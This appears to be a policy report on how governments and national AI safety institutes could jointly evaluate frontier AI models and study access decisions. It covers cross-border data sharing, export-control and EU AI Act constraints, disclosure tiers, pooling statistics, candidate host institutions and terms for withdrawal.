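The countries should publish their failures along with the data. The 2024 account prints Singapore's original score beside the corrected one, so other institutes can look for the same mistake. Readers also need the data to check the summaries. The 2025 report's detailed analysis finds that model E got worse as the temperature rose and model F did not, but its list of key findings swaps the two models. UK AISI repeats the error in its summary, so anyone who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

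The three institutes met weekly for up to two months to compare one model on a few public benchmarks. A 30-day preview would leave time for about four such meetings, so governments should practise the procedure on an older model first.

### How far this carries over to access decisions

The three exercises varied the languages, models and settings, but none compared the effects of access decisions by giving one group more access than another. Most of the tested models were open-weight, so nobody could withdraw them partway through. The July 2026 guidance doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out uplift studies and tests of safeguards and agents. The AI Security Institute says the Network will work on agents next.

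The division of labour in the joint tests is probably what carries over best to research on access decisions. Singapore ran most of the language tests and sent the responses to the other countries for marking. Three countries analysed transcripts of cyber tests that others had run. A government without access to a restricted model could take part in the same way if the government with access is allowed to share the transcripts.

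Comparing results between countries is a less reliable way to find mistakes in studies of access decisions. In 2024 the institutes knew something was wrong when their scores differed, because they had tested the same model. But if access to a model cuts repair times by seven days in British hospitals and three in Australian ones, both figures could be right. Governments would need another way to detect measurement errors. For example, every national cyber agency could scan the same dummy hospital network with 40 planted flaws. If one agency found 38 and another 25, they would need to resolve the difference before scanning real hospitals.

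Hospitals also use models through products with their own filters, tools and settings. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) makes the general point that people experience a model's risks through applications like these. Hospitals in two countries with access to the same model may therefore be using it through different products.

The Network could narrow the gap with a fourth exercise, a small version of the volunteer trial using an open-weight model. Each institute would compare only two kinds of access, filtered chat and fine-tuning, within its own country. The exercise would show whether several governments can get comparable results when they vary people's access to a model, though it wouldn't measure crime or economic growth.

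## Sharing models, data and findings across borders

Most of the models in the Network's joint tests were open-weight, so the institutes that ran them didn't need permission to share the transcripts with the others. Joint studies of restricted models are harder. If Britain, France and Kenya want to run part of the hospital study together, they may need to share access to the model, records of how hospitals used it, and findings. Contracts, trade secrets, privacy law, classification and export controls don't affect all three equally, so a government that can't share a model may still be able to share its findings.

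### Access to the model

A developer usually gives a national institute access for the institute's own work, so AISI presumably couldn't share its login with Kenyan researchers without asking the developer. Developers also worry about trade secrets, because deeper access lets an institute run better tests but may also let its staff learn how the developer built the model.

An institute that shares too freely could lose its own access. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that companies may withhold information from an institute that mishandles it, which is most damaging if the institute can't compel them to provide it. Thurnherr therefore advises Britain and the United States not to give the Network access to unreleased models by default, though they might give it to a trusted ally.

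Developers have less reason to worry if they know the terms in advance. The agreement could name the partner institutes and the kind of access each one gets. For example, Kenyan researchers might send prompts through AISI's servers without holding the weights. But if the developer is American, its consent may not be enough.

### When showing something counts as exporting it

The June directive invoked the American rule on "deemed exports", *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, which counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. *Part 734*, the rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), counts "visual or other inspection" as a release. Stanford's *Deemed Export* (2021), a guide for the university's researchers, adds that people can also release technology by talking about it or guiding someone through its use.

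If an American at CAISI in Maryland shows controlled source code on a screen to a Kenyan researcher on secondment there, the law treats this as an export to Kenya. It may require a licence, even though no file has left the building. The export counts as going to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. If the researcher had since become British, it would be an export to Britain, which may face fewer restrictions. If she had become American, the rule would not apply.

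It's less clear whether the rule covers someone who only chats with a model. The definition names technology and source code, excludes object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) and doesn't mention model weights. A chat user sees none of these. But the June directive also cut foreigners off from hosted models, so a research team can't rely on its own reading of the definition and should ask BIS for a written answer before foreign staff arrive.

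BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* exempts research that uses publicly available information, which should help with studies of models that anyone can download. It also exempts fundamental research, where the results are "ordinarily published and shared broadly within the scientific community". Researchers who plan to publish everything have a good claim to this exemption, but those who share their findings only with partner institutes may not. Keeping findings secret to make a study safer could therefore mean that the study needs a licence. Even if researchers publish everything, the exemption might cover only their results and not a controlled model that they use to get them.

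### Records of use

Records of use include the developer's logs, hospitals' incident reports and scans for open flaws. The logs may contain trade secrets, such as who the customers are and how the developer detects misuse. They may also contain personal data, because a nurse who asks the model for help with a broken records system might paste in part of a patient's file.

The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Atlantic Council (2026) explains that a country outside the EU has to offer substantially the same protection, called "essential equivalence", before Europeans' data can lawfully go there on that basis. Health data is among the most sensitive categories. A French hospital therefore can't simply send its logs to Nairobi. Deleting names may not be enough, since a note about a 97-year-old with a rare disease in a small town can still identify the patient.

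The hospital study can avoid most of this by using only the record described earlier, which doesn't require patient files or prompt text.

A list of hospitals with unfixed flaws would be very useful to criminals, so a government may classify it. Only people with a security clearance and a reason to see the list could then read it. A partner institute whose staff have no recognised clearance could not receive it, even if the developer and every hospital agreed.

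### Findings

Findings are usually the easiest thing to share. Thurnherr proposes that an institute first ask whether the information includes anything proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the Network. If either is yes, the institute should withhold it for now or share it only with a close ally. Less clear cases should be decided individually.

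The average change in open flaws across 300 hospitals would pass both tests, but a set of prompts that gets past the model's filters would fail the second. Thurnherr also thinks institutes can safely share incident definitions, evaluation standards and testing software. Countries need to agree on these before a joint study.

Thurnherr puts test results for an unreleased model in the most restricted category for sharing, but results that an institute shares after release need only a case-by-case decision. A partner government that wants to influence the release therefore can't easily get the results until the release decision has been made.

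Classification further limits which countries can share findings. Britain and Canada plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance, so a study that relied on these channels would leave out France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

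### What the EU AI Office may demand and pass on

The AI Office has the strongest published powers of the three main bodies, under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Article 91* lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

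The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the access may include the model's weights, the machines that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch how the Commission tests the model.

But these powers are for enforcing the Act, not for research in general. The Commission could probably justify requesting records of serious misuse, because those bear on systemic risk, but it would struggle to justify requesting data on how much time hospitals saved or on harm that occurred only in Kenya.

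Article 78 of the Act requires anyone who receives a model's documentation to protect trade secrets and keep the material secure, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's outside experts have the same duty. Information can still be shared within the EU. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply what is relevant within 30 days, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act*.

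Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in non-EU countries that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it's doubtful that they qualify. Governments that want the AI Office's confidential material for a joint study should settle this first, perhaps by routing the material through a regulator.

Trade secrets also slow disclosure within the EU. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), a company can obstruct access merely by asserting that information is confidential, and authorities may have to litigate before they see it. The July 2026 regulation partly fixes this for cases that could end in a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document, and can treat the document as not confidential if the company doesn't. The regulation doesn't extend this procedure to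 research with foreign partners.

### What the British and American institutes may pass on

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on developers' goodwill, which is no longer certain after the September withholding. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding. Under it, cooperation may include a programme for sharing technical information and work to deepen knowledge "across government", but its section on technical exchange doesn't mention other countries' governments. The memorandum also leaves any binding agreements in force, so the terms that matter may be in contracts that outsiders can't read.

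Britain agreed in May 2026 to share information on frontier capabilities and research findings with Australia's institute, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. The information could range from a general briefing to detailed scores for an unreleased model.

In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced CAISI's first two voluntary agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the institute access to major models before and after release, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart. NIST reported that by September 2025 the two institutes had worked together on security evaluations of both companies' systems. The United States can evidently share a good deal with Britain when the developers cooperate,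 but the 2024 announcement doesn't mention the Network's other eight members.

| Body | Basis for its access | What the public texts allow it to pass on | What they leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Legal powers under Articles 91 and 92 | Relevant model information to national authorities in the EU; confidential material to foreign regulators with an arrangement | Whether a foreign institute that isn't a regulator can qualify |
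| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Capability information and research findings to partners such as Australia | Whether this includes unreleased models, transcripts or developers' logs |
| US CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Feedback and joint evaluations with AISI | What any other government may receive |

Another obstacle is that the AI Office is a regulator, while AISI works with developers voluntarily. If AISI gives the Office something it learned from a developer, the Office might use it against that developer in an investigation. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two bodies test models together after release but work separately where a test needs sensitive information or access. Under that arrangement, the hospital study would mostly be joint work, since hospitals would already be using the model. A written promise to use shared data only for research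 would make developers more willing to agree to sharing, although a regulator may be unable to ignore evidence that a developer broke the rules.

### Three levels of disclosure

In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default. It asks them to publish the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Without these, readers can't judge whether a result applies to them. A score of 83 out of 100, for example, has a 95% interval of about 74 to 89, so a rival model that scores 87 may not be better.

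The institute would withhold dangerous content, such as questions about making weapons, as well as details of successful jailbreaks. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked the test and perhaps give harmless examples. The institute would also withhold a large share of the test questions, because developers may train later models on published ones. A model that scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on equally hard unpublished ones has probably seen some of the answers.

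The Canadian institute distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and developers should see. For a joint government study, its approach suggests three levels.

| Level | Who can see it | Examples from the hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Public findings | Anyone | The question, method and funding; the number of hospitals; the average effect and its interval; known weaknesses |
| Findings for partner institutes | Named staff at institutes that have accepted the same rules | Full test tasks; transcripts without working attacks; results by type of hospital |
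| Material for cleared officials | People with a clearance and a need to see it | Prompts that defeat the filters; names of hospitals with unfixed flaws; intelligence about attackers |

The levels shouldn't stop anyone from fixing a problem. The developer needs to see the prompts that defeat its filters, and a hospital needs to know about its own flaws, whether or not their staff have clearances. Material should also become more widely available as it becomes less dangerous. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a similar scheme for biology tests, in which evaluators can share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

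The Forum also says evaluators may publish less if a model turns out to be dangerous. This is sensible for a single test but misleading across many. Suppose governments run ten studies, of which seven find little extra misuse and three find a lot. If they publish only the seven, the public will see only reassuring results. The Forum notes an argument for being especially open when a test suggests that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That would help readers check the seven published studies, but they still wouldn't see the other three.

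Governments can reduce this bias by publishing a list of all their studies before starting them. But if they then withhold only the alarming results, attackers can use the gaps in the list to work out which models to try. A better rule is to set the level of disclosure for each subject beforehand. For instance, the prompts from jailbreak tests would go only to cleared officials and the developer, whatever the tests find, and the public would get a rough risk rating for every study. Officials should be able to override this rule in an emergency, but they should have to record doing so.

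### Pooling without moving raw data

Governments can often answer a joint question without exchanging the underlying records. For example, AISI could write a test, and CAISI could run it on a model that AISI can't access and share only the scores. AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, makes this easier because several other national institutes already use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. CAISI would still need permission to share the scores.

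The drawback is that whoever runs the test sees the questions. A British test might reveal which weaknesses worry British officials, and a developer could train its next model on the questions. The paper *Position* (2025) argues that external evaluation needs privacy on both sides, and explores cryptography and special hardware as solutions. For example, a secure chip can run a test in memory that neither side can read, then sign a statement that proves which program it ran, but not whether the test was a good one.

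Another option is a secure room, where visiting researchers analyse records and take out only the results that staff have checked. The Commission's July 2026 regulation offers a model for the rules, although it was written for companies that face a fine. Outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted file if the Commission knows their names in advance and they don't work for the company. They may use the documents only for the case and show them only to people who have signed the same terms. The Commission can require them to read the file on its premises.

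Whether the room helps depends on which country it is in. European personal data can stay in a room in Paris while Kenyan researchers travel there to analyse it. A room in Maryland would not help those researchers study controlled American source code, because letting them see the code there is already a deemed export.

The easiest method is for each country to analyse its own records and share only summary statistics. These can still reveal secrets if the groups are small. Suppose a country reports an average of 20 open flaws per hospital across 12 hospitals, then an average of 19 after removing one hospital. Anyone can work out that the removed hospital has 12 × 20 − 11 × 19 = 31 open flaws. Countries should therefore fix the groups in advance and not report on very small ones.

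### Combining results from two countries

Suppose two countries each measure how much access to a model raises a hospital's chance of clearing its backlog of serious flaws within six months. Each reports the effect as the logarithm of a ratio. The first reports 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20, and the second reports 0.50 with a standard error of 0.30.

The usual method weights each result by one over the square of its standard error, so that more precise results count more. The first country's weight is 1/0.20² = 25 and the second's is 1/0.30² ≈ 11.1, for a total of 36.1. The combined effect is (25 × 0.30 + 11.1 × 0.50)/36.1 ≈ 0.36, and its standard error is 1/√36.1 ≈ 0.17.

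| | Log effect | Standard error | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.35 | 0.91 to 2.00 |
| Second country | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.92 to 2.97 |
| Combined | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.44 | 1.04 to 1.99 |

Neither country could rule out on its own that access made no difference, because both intervals include a ratio of 1. By combining their results, they could narrowly rule it out. They exchanged only four numbers, but in a simple study like this one, pooling the full records would have given nearly the same answer. If a country publishes its interval, as the Canadian institute recommends, others can calculate the standard error from it and add the country's result to their own without asking for more data.

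The calculation assumes that the true effect is the same in both countries. If true effects varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example of biology trials, the combined effect would be about 0.38 with a standard error of 0.22, and its interval would again include zero. Two results are too few to estimate how much effects vary, so the countries would have to guess or find more partners.

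The method also fails for very rare incidents. If a country had no incidents among hospitals with the model, the ratio is zero and has no logarithm. Countries should share counts in that case, such as "0 incidents in 1,000 deployments".

### What outsiders can no longer check

A journalist or academic who receives only the four numbers can repeat the arithmetic but can't check how either country got its result. Suppose the second country wrongly excluded several hospitals that did badly with the model, and its effect should have been 0.10. A reader couldn't detect this mistake from the four numbers, but correcting it would lower the combined effect to about 0.24, with the same standard error, and the effect would no longer be significant.

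Outsiders also can't tell whether the two results are independent. A private hospital chain might use one security team for its hospitals in both countries, so a bad month for that team would affect both results. If this gave the two errors a correlation of 0.3, the combined standard error would rise from 0.17 to 0.19, and the result would just miss significance. Outsiders can't examine questions that the governments didn't ask either, such as whether small hospitals gained less than large ones.

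Countries can make some of these mistakes less likely by publishing their analysis code and running it on invented data with a known answer. This tests the code, but not whether staff recorded the real incidents properly. To check the records, each country could let an auditor from a third country into its secure room to compare a random sample of, say, 50 hospital records with the original documents. If 5% of the records were wrong, the auditor would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but would no longer have to rely entirely on the governments whose access decisions the study evaluates.

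## Choosing an institution and its terms

A joint study needs somebody to appoint and pay that auditor, hold the shared results, follow up with countries that report late and decide what happens when a government pulls out. Several existing bodies could do this work, though none was designed for it. Those with the best access to models are small, and the largest have no access.

### What a host needs

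The six governments in the hospital study would want a host that doesn't depend on an AI company's goodwill and can get access to the model, keep a list of unfixed flaws secret, start within weeks and pay its staff for several years. They would also want enough countries in the study to reveal effects abroad.

A host doesn't need its own access to a model or a secure building, because member institutes can run the tests and keep sensitive records themselves. Slow decisions are harder to work around, especially if every member has to approve every study. If each member has an independent 95% chance of approving a study by the deadline, the chance that all of them do is 77% for five members, 60% for ten and 34% for 21. A large group therefore needs a rule that lets willing members start without the rest.

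Independence from developers often conflicts with access. An institute that tests models by agreement with developers has a reason not to annoy them, while a body with no ties to developers usually has no models to test.

| Possible host | Access to models | Protection of secrets | Speed | Money | Members | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Whatever each member has | Depends on each member | Months | Members pay their own costs | Ten, including the US and Kenya | Partial; most members need developers' consent |
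| UK–Canada partnership | What the two institutes have | Good | Weeks | None announced | Two | Partial |
| Five Eyes | Good if Washington shares | Very good | Fast | National budgets | Five | Partial; some agencies also use the models |
| G7 | None of its own | Depends on each member | Varies with the chair | No permanent budget | Seven and the EU | Fair |
| OECD | None of its own | Adequate for statistics | Slow | Permanent budget | About 40, mostly wealthy | Good |
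| UN scientific panel | None | Poor fit for secrets | Yearly, with shorter briefs | UN support and donations | 40 experts from all regions | Good |
| International AI Safety Report | None | Poor fit for secrets | Yearly, with shorter updates | British support | Experts from about 30 countries | Good |

These ratings are rough judgements, and a body's access can change in a week.

### Comparing the hosts

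The Network is the only candidate that has run the same tests in several countries and worked out why the scores differed. Its new mandate emphasises rigorous and comparable ways to assess AI, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. That covers much of what a joint study needs, but not the work in hospitals. The Network would have to recruit people who know how to run field trials, and find money for them.

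Its coordinator, Britain, could also lose access to American models. It spent weeks in the autumn negotiating to keep that access. If it lost access during a study, it could still organise the work but couldn't check the American results itself, so it shouldn't be the only member that holds the data.

Two governments can move faster than ten, and Britain and Canada already have a partnership between their AI institutes, which began in 2024 and was renewed on 13 October. The Cabinet Office says they will regularly exchange information on model capabilities and evaluation methods, work on compatible security standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement gives no budget or terms for leaving. Two countries are too few to answer some questions, such as the average effect in the earlier biology example, but the partnership would be a good place to write and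 test a study design before inviting other governments.

The Five Eyes countries have shared secrets for decades, so their channels are suitable for passing on the names of vulnerable hospitals or intelligence about attackers. Their interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they promised to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which model characteristics might call for more government scrutiny and compared lessons from each country's AI emergency exercises.

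The ministers promised timely access but didn't specify who would get it or how soon. Within a month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI. This may not have broken the promise, since an American official could argue that access after US testing is still timely. But Britain's membership in its closest intelligence alliance evidently didn't stop the US government from making the request. The alliance would also be a poor host for a whole study, because outsiders could check very little of the work.

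The G7 includes three of the Five Eyes countries, along with France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the EU. Its digital ministers adopted a declaration in Paris on 29 May 2026 that includes secure AI among its priorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology* (2026). The group can bring together leaders and company heads, but it has no permanent staff, and its chair changes every January, so an 18-month study would have at least two chairs. The United States, home to most leading developers, is due to take over from France in 2027 and would then set the agenda.

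The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has permanent staff, and its members fund it by formula. It has long experience in getting countries to collect statistics the same way. It already monitors AI incidents in the news and has published a common format for reporting them. It can't require anyone to provide a model, but it could hold a study's money and its incident counts. Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network but not to the OECD, so they would need a special arrangement to take part on equal terms.

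The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, review existing research. In September the UN panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged AI labs and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Neither is a suitable host, because each would have too few studies to review, as would a panel modelled on the IPCC. They could help by choosing questions and judging finished studies, and their judgement will be more credible if they haven't run the studies themselves.

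The Network is therefore the best host for the common method, and a smaller group of its members would sign up to each study. The OECD could hold the money, and members that already have secure channels could use them for the few records that need secrecy. Dividing the work this way causes delays when one body has to wait for another, so each study should have one director with the authority to settle routine disputes.

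### What governments promised in autumn 2026

Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations on 21 September. Leaders of 20 countries and the EU signed the joint statement, which calls for companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

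The Call creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign at the launch, so most of the governments demanding access can't grant it. Of the Network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore signed at the launch.

Those governments could still do a lot together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the statement "just a call to action" but says it may be a sign that middle powers (influential countries that don't dominate AI as the United States and China do) are building the networks they need. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, and convened a meeting of ministers three days before the Call.

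President Emmanuel Macron brought seven companies into the discussion on 9 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK and the US Treasury secretary joined his meeting in person or by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework, with shared standards and tools, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

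ABC Color reports that the signatories have committed to building on the Network's work, publishing the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and collecting them in a public directory. They will also strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promise to help qualified independent experts evaluate their models.

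The French presidency announced no timetable and no penalties (Libnanews, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks effective enforcement. That would be a serious weakness in rules on dangerous models, but it matters less for a directory, which can be useful even if only half of the signatories contribute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed at the time that countries could supervise models in different ways. Countries that do so can still use the same evidence.

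The directory will be of limited use for access decisions if it contains only model scores. Each entry should also give the access style, the safeguards, the dates and the comparison group, and a study of people should have an entry even if it finds no effect. Entries should state results as estimates with standard errors so others can combine them. Someone other than the developer should decide which results are too sensitive to include, because a company could be tempted to describe an embarrassing result as a dangerous one.

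### Three precedents

Since 1981, the OECD's system of Mutual Acceptance of Data has helped chemical companies avoid repeating safety tests for different countries. Before then, a company that wanted to sell a pesticide in 20 countries might have had to repeat the same animal study for several of them. Now, if a test in one participating country follows the OECD's test guidelines and laboratory rules, all the others accept the results. Each government still makes its own decision, so one can ban a pesticide that another permits on the same evidence.

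The laboratory rules matter because manufacturers usually pay for the tests. In the 1970s American investigators found that a large commercial laboratory had falsified results. National inspectors now visit laboratories, and teams from other countries check the inspectors. The system covers all OECD members and several other countries, including India, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals saved governments and companies more than €300 million a year.

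A similar agreement could let Kenya rely on a British test of a model's safeguards. Unlike a chemical, however, a model may not stay the same over time or between places. A developer can change its filters overnight, and two hosts may run different versions under one name. Acceptance would therefore have to apply to an exact version with exact settings, and expire when either changed. Shared test results would also not show what happens to people after a product goes on sale. An animal study shows only whether a pesticide can be toxic, just as a cyber range shows only whether a model can hack.

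The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a looser arrangement for research. Its members began setting up technology collaboration programmes after the oil crisis of the 1970s, and there are now about 40, involving some 6,000 experts from more than 50 countries. Countries join only the programmes that interest them. In a cost-shared project, they pay into a common fund and use it to hire somebody to do the work. In a task-shared project, each country does an agreed part at its own expense and shares its results with the others.

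The hospital study could combine national and common funding. Each of the six countries might spend £500,000 a year on measurements in its own hospitals, while a common fund of £1 million a year paid for the statisticians, the auditor and the dummy network that tests everyone's scanners. If Australia left, the others would lose the Australian hospitals and one contribution to the common fund, but their own measurements would continue.

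However, energy researchers can buy or build a turbine and keep it if a partner leaves, whereas an AI study built around one company's hosted model could lose access if a partner leaves or a government cuts it off. Task-sharing also tends to neglect dull work. Every country might volunteer to test a famous new model while none offers to check the incident records. A study therefore needs a common fund to pay for such work, even when most members would rather do their own research.

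Medicines regulators go further and divide the assessment. The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK form the Access Consortium, which began with four members in 2007 and serves about 150 million people. A company submits the same application to at least two of them. One regulator might examine how the company makes the drug, while another examines the clinical trials. They review one another's reports and send the company joint questions, but each decides for itself whether to approve the drug.

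AI institutes could divide a 30-day preview in the same way. Britain might test the model's hacking ability, Canada its safeguards, and Singapore how well both work in other languages. Each would spend a month on one subject instead of ten days on each of three. Four of the consortium's five countries are already in the Network, so some of their officials could ask colleagues in their own country how to run such an arrangement.

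The main difference between drugs and AI is the developer's incentives. A drug company needs approval before it can sell, so it hands over its trial data and answers questions. In most countries an AI company can sell without approval, so it has little reason to prepare a complete file for five governments at once. A drug application also contains finished clinical trials, while AI models are usually released before anyone has run a trial with people. Dividing the assessment would save time on tests that institutes already know how to do, but it wouldn't produce the missing evidence on effects.

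### Small groups and large ones

Supporters of a small group have practical reasons. Five allies with compatible clearances can exchange a transcript of a successful attack in a day. A larger group would have to remove the useful details first, and might still leak what remained. Developers are more likely to agree to three named institutes than to 20. A small group can also agree on a study design during a short preview, and its members are less likely to join only to learn about a rival's defences.

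Supporters of a large group worry that a small one would miss harm outside its member countries. For example, wider access could help hospitals in five allied countries while criminals use stolen accounts only against hospitals elsewhere. Even an honest study of the five countries would report a benefit and no harm. Governments outside the group would also have little reason to accept its findings, particularly if the findings justified keeping a model from them. When Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, backed the Call, he said that the risks cross borders and that he wants to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

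The arguments for a small group and for a large one are partly about different tasks. Secrecy is a reason to limit who sees attack transcripts, but not who helps choose the questions or count the incidents. A large group could agree on the definitions and receive the results, while a few institutes handled the restricted model. Countries outside the smaller group would still have to trust it. It would help to let them choose the auditor and to give them a majority on the committee that selects the questions.

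China's role is harder to decide. It isn't in the Network, but it is home to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, whose open-weight models would be natural subjects for a joint study. Other governments can download those models without China's help, but they can't see how people inside China use them, and they get no warning of the next release.

There are good reasons to keep China out of some work. Joint tests of how much AI models help with hacking or weapons could aid a military rival, and the United States might share less with any group that included China. Chinese researchers might also be unable to publish results that embarrass a Chinese company. This concern applies to other governments too, since CAISI in the United States has stopped publishing its research.

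A limited role for Chinese institutes would avoid most of these problems. They could help define a serious incident, run the same harmless tests on open-weight models and exchange summary results, without receiving restricted models or attack transcripts. China already takes part in many of the IEA's research programmes without being a full member. On 20 September, American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. Britain could propose the common definitions when it chairs the G20 in 2027, because the United States and China are both members.

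Countries with little testing capacity can still contribute to a joint study. Sierra Leone has no leading AI company, but a study that ignores its hospitals, banks and criminals will miss some effects. Its hospitals could also serve as a comparison group while they wait for access to a model. The Call's signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which a joint study could provide by training and paying local staff.

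Poorer countries could easily end up collecting data while richer partners write the conclusions. They should have a vote on the research question, a place among the authors and a date by which their own hospitals get the model if it proves useful. The agreement should count contributed work in staff months. If it used pounds, a year of a Kenyan researcher's time would count for less than a year of a British researcher's, though both do the same job. Members could then pay into the common fund according to national income.

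### Terms that survive a withdrawal

A government may leave a study, lose access to the model while staying in the study, or be ordered to stop sharing. The agreement should cover each of these cases before the study starts, when nobody knows which governments will be affected.

Members of IEA programmes can typically leave with 12 months' notice, after which the others adjust their shares of the common fund. The same notice period would suit a three-year study. During those 12 months, the departing country would keep paying and finish the measurements it had started. Developers should also give perhaps 30 days' notice before ending access, except in an emergency.

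Notice wouldn't have helped in June, when the Commerce Department's directive took effect immediately. Countries should therefore deposit their agreed records throughout the study. If they do so weekly, a sudden order in one country would make the others lose at most a week of its data, rather than the 26 weeks they could lose if records were deposited only at the end of a six-month study. The agreement should give the remaining members a permanent right to use whatever they have received, and at least two governments should hold copies. The deposits should contain only material that can lawfully stay abroad, such as monthly counts of open flaws.

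If a government leaves, the remaining members also need to know how to analyse its incomplete data. A government could leave because it dislikes the early results, so dropping its hospitals from the analysis might remove the worst results. The main analysis should include all the data up to its departure, and the team should report how the findings change without that country.

A government is more likely to keep receiving incident data if national law requires companies to report it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will consider legislation on reporting serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House. Under such a law, a developer that stopped cooperating with AISI would still have to report those incidents.

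Using models from several companies protects a study against a government cutoff only if the companies are under different governments. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 15% chance that a home government cuts off foreign users from all its companies' models, and a 5% chance that any one company withdraws its model for its own reasons. A study using two American models would have about a 15% chance of losing both in a year. With one American and one French model, and the same risks in both countries, the chance would be about 4%. The September request covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding a second American company wouldn't have protected AISI.

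Uppsala University (2026) describes a more ambitious option. It warns that countries that rely on foreign models risk having access selectively withheld, and proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own. This would give a study a supplier that the US government doesn't control, though a member of the partnership might one day withhold access itself. It would also take far more time and money than any study, so it isn't a reason to delay one.

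An open-weight fallback is available now. The team would choose a model before the study starts, save the same version in every country and give it to a small group of hospitals alongside the restricted one. If the restricted model were later withdrawn, this overlap would be the team's only basis for estimating what it would have achieved. Suppose that after two months the restricted model has cut open flaws by 20% and the open-weight model by 12%. The restricted model is then withdrawn, and by the sixth month the open-weight model has cut them by 18%. If the ratio between the two stayed the same, the restricted model would have reached about 30%, though that is a rough guess. The fallback is less useful for studying misuse, because a hosted model's account checks and filters don't apply to downloaded weights.

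The common fund needs protection against the loss of its largest contributor. If one country pays 40% of the £1 million a year and leaves without notice after the first year, the study loses £800,000 of the remaining £2 million. Requiring a year's notice would reduce the shortfall to £400,000. Also capping each member's share at 25% would reduce it to £250,000, which a reserve of about 8% of the three-year budget would cover. Members should pay each year's share in advance. The fund could also accept money from developers, provided they pay under a general levy and have no say over which studies it supports.

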